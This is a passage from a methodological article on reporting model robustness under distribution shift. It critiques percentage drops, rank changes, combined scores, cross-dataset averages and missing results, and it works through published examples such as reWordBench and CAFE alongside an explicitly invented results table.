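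Counting only the questions a model first got right penalizes weak models more than strong ones, because a larger share of weak models' right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 20 of the answers on a 100-question, four-option test and guesses the other 80 afresh each time. On average it gets 20 + 80 / 4 = 40 right. On a second attempt, three quarters of its lucky guesses turn wrong, so it loses 15 of its 40 right answers, or 37.5%, even if the test hasn't changed. A model that knows 80 of the answers gets 85 right on average and loses 3.75 of them, or 4.4%. Guessing can therefore make weak models look fragile on this measure, even though the floor effect makes them look robust on percentage drop.

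The share of all items that changed has a different bias. A model that is right on 4% of clean items and 2% of shifted ones can't change on more than 6% of them, however unstable it is. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which reorders the options in multiple-choice questions, found that more accurate models changed their answers less often (rank correlation −0.95). It also warns that a low rate of change doesn't imply high accuracy.

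### Places gained in a ranking

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) ranked 1,174 image classifiers by accuracy on ImageNet, then ranked them again after adding random noise to the photographs. Their measure is the rank with noise minus the rank without it. A model that moves from 50th to 20th scores −30, and a more negative score means better robustness.

The argument for using change in rank depends on each model's accuracy falling in roughly a straight line as the noise increases. One model can then overtake another only by losing points more slowly, and the change in rank is the net number of models overtaken. This measure defines robustness as overtaking other models in the collection, so the size of the change depends on which models are included and how close their scores are.

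One classifier's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 58.4%, but it rose 506 places in the ranking. Another's fell from 87.4% to 77.3%, and it rose 5 places. The second lost fewer points and a smaller share of its accuracy, but it started in 49th place and could have risen at most 48.

Kim and colleagues caution against reading a single value alone. They compare pairs of models that differ in one design choice, such as the size of the patches a model divides an image into. In one pair, the model with larger patches gained 506 places and the other gained 375, which suggests that larger patches help. But the model with larger patches was less accurate on noisy images (58.4% against 62.2%), as it was in every such pair in their main table. Their case for lower image resolution is stronger, because the lower-resolution model was also more accurate under noise in 9 of the 12 pairs. In separate experiments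 with ResNet-50, a larger first filter, the closest equivalent of a larger patch, did raise accuracy on noisy images.

### Combining accuracy and stability in one score

Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, tested models that answer questions about charts, using blurred or stained images and misspelt questions. They wanted a score that would not treat equal losses as equivalent when the models' clean accuracies differ. With accuracies as proportions, their score at each level of severity is:

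robustness = 1 − (1 − shifted) / ((shifted / clean)² + 1 / clean)

The final score is the average over three levels. Moured and colleagues say it is 1 when accuracy doesn't fall and 0 when the model fails completely, but the formula doesn't have these limits. If the shifted accuracy is zero, the score is 1 minus the clean accuracy.

| Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 80% to 80% | 0.91 |
| 80% to 75% | 0.88 |
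| 60% to 55% | 0.82 |
| 4% to 2% | 0.96 |
| 4% to 0% | 0.96 |
| 80% to 0% | 0.20 |

A model whose accuracy falls from 4% to 0% therefore scores better than one that stays at 80%. For models whose accuracy doesn't change, the score is lowest when clean accuracy is about 41% and rises on either side.

The published results don't include the worst cases of this, because the clean accuracies are all between 59% and 88%. In that range, the formula mainly raises the scores of more accurate models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.5% on clean images to an average of 59.3% on altered ones, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 87.8% to 70.2%. GPT-4o lost fewer points and had the smaller percentage drop (18% against 20%), but Qwen2.5-VL has the higher combined score, 81.8 against 79.5 out of 100.

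Preferring Qwen2.5-VL is reasonable, since it was right more often on the altered images. But the formula sets how much extra accuracy offsets a larger drop, and a reader who sees only the combined score can't tell whether a high score reflects high accuracy or a small drop.

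## Averaging over datasets and laying out the results table

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% on one dataset and from 4% to 2% on another. The percentage drops are 10% and 50%, which average 30%. But the model's average accuracy falls from 47% to 41.5%, a percentage drop of 11.7%.

Both figures are correct, but they weight the datasets differently. The 30% figure gives the two datasets equal weight. The 11.7% figure weights each dataset by its clean score, so the first has 90/94 of the weight and the large drop on the second barely affects the result. Pooling the correct answers from both datasets gives a third figure. If the first dataset has 100 questions and the second has 1,000, the total number of correct answers falls from 130 to 101, a drop of 22.3%. Anyone reporting an "average drop" therefore needs to state what they averaged and in which order.

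### Choosing an average

Within a dataset, it is usually best to sum the values and then divide once. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) compares daily forecasts for European electricity markets with a simple baseline. It sums the errors over all days before dividing, because otherwise one calm day on which the baseline was nearly right could dominate the average.

Errors in different units can't be added across datasets, so each dataset needs its own ratio before any averaging. A geometric mean suits ratios because halving and doubling cancel out. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the course of training runs, gives an example with error ratios of 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.61, while their ordinary mean is 0.875.

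For the model at the start of this section, the geometric mean of the two ratios is √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67, a drop of 33%. Dividing the geometric mean of the shifted scores by that of the clean scores also gives 0.67, so it no longer matters whether you average before or after dividing. However, if any shifted score is zero, the average drop is 100%. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 forecasting tasks, limits this problem by clipping each ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

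A median resists extreme values, which is why *TS-Fault* used one, but it can also hide failures. Drops of 2%, 3%, 4%, 95% and 100% have a median of 4%.

Average ranks and win rates help when the scores have no common scale, but they don't measure the size of each win, and they change when someone adds a model to the comparison. In Genov and colleagues' wind and solar results, one tree-based model beat the grid operators' forecasts in only 44% of contests, yet its total error was about the same as theirs.

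### Accuracy drops and error growth need separate columns

With 20% of the columns missing, CatBoost lost 3.5% of its accuracy in *TabFSBench* and its RMSE grew by 25.0%. The average of the two, 14.3%, isn't meaningful because it depends on the choice of error metric. If RMSE grew by 25% on every dataset, mean squared error would grow by 56%, and using it instead would raise the average to 30% for the same predictions.

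Changing the sign of one measure doesn't help, because error can grow without limit and a few bad regression results could still dominate the average.

### Blank cells

Leaving undefined drops out of the average can make a model look more robust because it failed on a dataset. Suppose two models each have drops of 10% on two datasets. On a third, the first model scores zero on both clean and shifted data, so its drop is undefined, while the second falls from 5% to 2%, a drop of 60%. Averaging only the defined drops gives 10% for the first model and 27% for the second, so the first looks more robust.

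The same problem arises when researchers can't run a model on every dataset, which *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) describes as increasingly common because of the cost. Zhu and colleagues compared six language models. For four of them, they averaged the drops over 13 datasets, but for Vicuna and Llama 2 they used only nine, because these two models' output on the other four was meaningless. The averages for Vicuna (69%) and Llama 2 (51%) therefore leave out the datasets on which they failed completely. The choice of datasets also affects the other models' averages. UL2 and GPT-4 both average 8% over all 13 datasets, but over the nine that all six models share, UL2 averages 5% and GPT-4 still averages 8%.

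The safest fix is to average only over datasets where every model has a defined result, and to report how many there are. Shchur and colleagues instead replace a failed result with the baseline's error, which at least doesn't reward a model for crashing. Genov and colleagues leave failures out, but they argue that this is defensible only because they run every model themselves. If developers submitted their own forecasts, they could skip the difficult days.

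### Comparing two drops with uncertainty

An interval for each model's drop is not enough to compare two models. The same test items usually produce all four scores, so an unlucky draw of hard items tends to affect both models. Paired resampling takes this into account:

1. Make a table with one row per test item and four columns, for each model's result on the clean and shifted versions.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the original. Keep the four results in each row together.
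3. Recalculate the four scores, the two drops and the difference between the drops.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval to report.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses paired resampling to compare trained language models with their base model. It samples five forecasts per question and includes all five whenever it draws that question in a resample.

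Comparing two models on the same resamples can change the conclusion. Suppose their drops are 12% and 10%, each with a standard error of 1 point. The separate intervals, roughly 10% to 14% and 8% to 12%, overlap. But if the drops have a correlation of 0.8 across the resamples, the standard error of their difference is √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63 points. The interval for the difference is then 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero. Shchur and colleagues report intervals only for pairs of models, because separate intervals ignore this correlation.

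The rows also need to be independent. Genov and colleagues resample whole days, because all the forecasts for one day share the same weather. If ten forest plots share a weather station, the stations are the units to resample. Shchur and colleagues instead resample whole tasks, to test whether one model's lead would survive a different choice of datasets.

Resampling items says nothing about what would happen if the developers trained the model again or a different sensor failed. Suppose the difference between two drops has a standard error of 1 point from the choice of items. It also varies with a standard deviation of 3 points over five pairs of training runs and 4 points over ten random sets of missing columns. If these sources are independent, the combined standard error is:

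√(1² + 3²/5 + 4²/10) = 2.1 points

The interval is then about twice as wide as the one from items alone. Both models should be tested with the same ten sets of missing columns, so that neither has an easier test.

Random variation should stay separate from deliberate changes in severity. Perciballi and colleagues calculate error bars over cross-validation folds and perturbation levels together, so a model that steadily gets worse as the shift grows has a wide error bar even if every result is precise. They also mark a result as significant if any one level passes the test. With ten independent levels and a 5% threshold, at least one would pass by chance about 40% of the time. The levels are related, so the true figure is lower, but it is probably still well above 5%.

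### A complete results table

The two models below, X and Y, are invented. Y has the same design as X, but its developers hid random columns during training to make it more robust. The shift is a failed sensor, and the test set has 2,000 forest plots. One task is to classify each plot as healthy or diseased, scored by accuracy. The other is to predict the number of diseased trees, scored by RMSE.

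| Task and model | Clean score | Shifted score | Floor score | Retrained reference | Loss | Percentage drop or growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, X | 90.0% | 72.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% | 18.0 points | 20.0% drop (18.0 to 22.0) |
| Accuracy, Y | 84.0% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% | 8.0 points | 9.5% drop (7.7 to 11.4) |
| Accuracy, X minus Y | 6.0 (4.5 to 7.5) | −4.0 (−5.7 to −2.3) | – | – | 10.0 points | 10.5 (8.3 to 12.6) |
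| RMSE, X | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 trees | 75% growth (69 to 81) |
| RMSE, Y | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 trees | 25% growth (20 to 30) |
| RMSE, X minus Y | −2.0 (−2.2 to −1.8) | −0.5 (−0.7 to −0.3) | – | – | 1.5 trees | 50 (44 to 56) |

The 95% intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test plots, and they assume a moderate correlation between the two models' results. A real table would also state the number of training runs, how the missing columns were chosen and what replaced them.

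If the sensor has failed permanently, only the shifted scores matter. Y classifies better, at 76% against X's 72%, but X counts trees better, with an error of 7.0 against Y's 7.5. Someone who looked only at the last column would choose Y for both tasks.

If the sensor fails only some of the time, the choice of classifier depends on how often. Let *q* be the share of plots with the failed sensor. X's overall accuracy is 90 − 18*q* and Y's is 84 − 8*q*. They are equal at the break-even share:

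break-even share = X's lead on clean data / (X's lead on clean data + Y's lead on shifted data) = 6 / (6 + 4) = 60%

X is the better choice if the sensor is down for less than 60% of plots, and Y if it is down for more. The 60% break-even point is uncertain, with an interval of roughly 48% to 72%. For counting trees, X is better with or without the sensor.

The formula works for accuracy and other scores that average over items. RMSE requires averaging the squared errors before taking the root, and F1 has to be recalculated on the mixed data.

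Hiding columns during training deserves some credit for robustness in classification, because it raised shifted accuracy by 4 points, although it lowered clean accuracy by 6. It deserves no credit for robustness in counting trees, because the shifted error rose even though the growth in error fell from 75% to 25%. The retrained reference supports this, since only 1 tree of X's 3-tree rise in error was avoidable, while all of Y's 1.5-tree rise was. The developers would have to repeat the comparison over several training runs before crediting the training method in general.

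### Break-even shares in a real case

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score language models' answers and help train those models. They altered the questions and answers with typos, paraphrases and other changes that should not affect which answer is better. They then compared a standard reward model with a "regularized" one, trained to give paraphrases similar scores.

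| Category | Standard, original to altered | Regularized, original to altered | Break-even share of altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% to 78.3% | 90.5% to 82.6% | 42% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% to 54.1% | 66.4% to 57.7% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% to 65.9% | 84.9% to 69.1% | 35% |
| Safety | 84.6% to 75.3% | 78.9% to 73.1% | none |

The regularized model loses fewer points of accuracy in every category when the text is altered. On safety questions, though, the standard model is more accurate on both the original and the altered text, so it is also more accurate on any mix of the two. Wu and colleagues describe the robustness gains as consistent, which is true of the points lost but not of accuracy on the altered text.

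### Checking a claim that gives only a percentage drop

When a paper reports that its method cuts the percentage drop from 30% to 10%, the first thing to look for is the clean and shifted scores. Any two of the clean score, shifted score, points lost and percentage drop are enough to work out the other two, unless they are averages over several datasets.

If the paper also reports that the ordinary model lost 24 points and the new one lost 5, readers can calculate the clean scores as 24 / 0.30 = 80 and 5 / 0.10 = 50. The shifted scores are then 56 and 45, so the new model scores lower on both the clean and the shifted data despite its smaller percentage drop. If the paper gives only the two percentages, readers can't tell which model works better under the shift.

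The next step is to find the floor score and check how far above it each model started and ended. After that, some warning signs are worth looking for:

- The headline is a multiplier, such as "four times more robust". It divides one percentage drop by another, so it can be huge when the smaller drop is close to zero.
- The percent sign stands for points. Wu and colleagues list the standard model's loss on chat as 15.3%, but that is the difference between 93.6% and 78.3%. The percentage drop is 16.3%.
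- Averages don't match their parts. Zhu and colleagues give the average drop from word-level attacks as 39% in their introduction and 33% in their results. For the stronger of the two word-level attacks, the plain average of the 13 published figures is 35%.
- The paper gives no sample sizes or number of training runs.

### The Folktables results in *CAFE*

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds new table columns from existing ones, guided by estimates of which columns cause the outcome. The paper's main claim is that this method reduces the drop under distribution shift by up to four times compared with GRFG, a similar method without the causal guidance.

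The appendix gives both scores, so readers can check part of this. The data come from Folktables, a collection built from US Census surveys and introduced in *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). One task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other is to predict whether they have a job. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

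| Task and shift | Columns | Clean F1 | Shifted F1 | Percentage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | Original | 0.811 | 0.688 | 15.2% |
| | GRFG | 0.812 | 0.633 | 22.1% |
| | CAFE | 0.799 | 0.737 | 7.8% |
| Employment, California to Texas | Original | 0.809 | 0.666 | 17.7% |
| | GRFG | 0.750 | 0.392 | 47.8% |
| | CAFE | 0.804 | 0.765 | 4.9% |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | Original | 0.688 | 0.597 | 13.2% |
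| | GRFG | 0.757 | 0.371 | 50.9% |
| | CAFE | 0.789 | 0.721 | 8.6% |

All nine drops match the scores to within 0.1 percentage points, and the paper's "robust ratio" is the share of the clean score that remains. The drops needed checking because Malarkkan and colleagues write that "correcting the degradation calculation does not change the robustness ranking" without saying what the error was. Anyone quoting drops from an earlier version should therefore recalculate them.

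CAFE also scores higher after the shift, beating the original columns by 4.9, 9.9 and 12.4 points of F1. On the first two tests, its clean F1 is lower by about a point or less. On the third, it already led by 10.1 points before the shift, so most of its lead there does not come from robustness.

The comparison with GRFG is less informative, because GRFG seems to have failed completely on two of the tests. A model that always predicts the most common class, which makes up a share *p* of the rows, has a macro-F1 of *p* / (1 + *p*). Ding and colleagues give that share as 63.1% for income and 56.7% for employment, across the US in 2018. Such a model would therefore score about 0.39 on income and 0.36 on employment, though the scores will differ somewhat from state to state. GRFG's scores on the shifted data were close to these, at 0.371 for income in 2018 and 0.392 for employment in Texas.

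GRFG also scored below the original columns after all three shifts, although the text gives the number as two. Its new columns may have been that fragile, or there may have been an error in calculating them for the new data. Either way, the original columns are a better baseline than GRFG for judging CAFE. CAFE's drop is 1.5 to 3.7 times smaller than the original columns' drop, and 2.8 to nearly 10 times smaller than GRFG's.

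The "up to four times" figure appears to come from a different table, which gives average drops of 28.1% for GRFG and 7.1% for CAFE under artificial shifts. Those averages combine F1 on seven classification datasets with a skill score on eight regression datasets. The skill score has no lower limit, so a few bad regression results could account for much of GRFG's drop. CAFE's average clean score in that table is 0.773, but its 15 scores in the main results average 0.796. In a third table, which separates the artificial shifts by type and severity, GRFG's drops are only 1.7 to 3.0 times as large as CAFE's.

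The Folktables table has no intervals and no spread over training runs, even though CAFE's search for new columns involves chance. With so many rows in the census data, the choice of test items probably matters less than the random seed. The table also covers only three of the six possible combinations of task and shift. The other three would be easy to add, because Folktables has labelled data for every state and for each year from 2014 to 2018. The same data would make it easy to add a retrained reference for Ohio, Texas or 2018, which would show how much of CAFE's remaining drop was avoidable.
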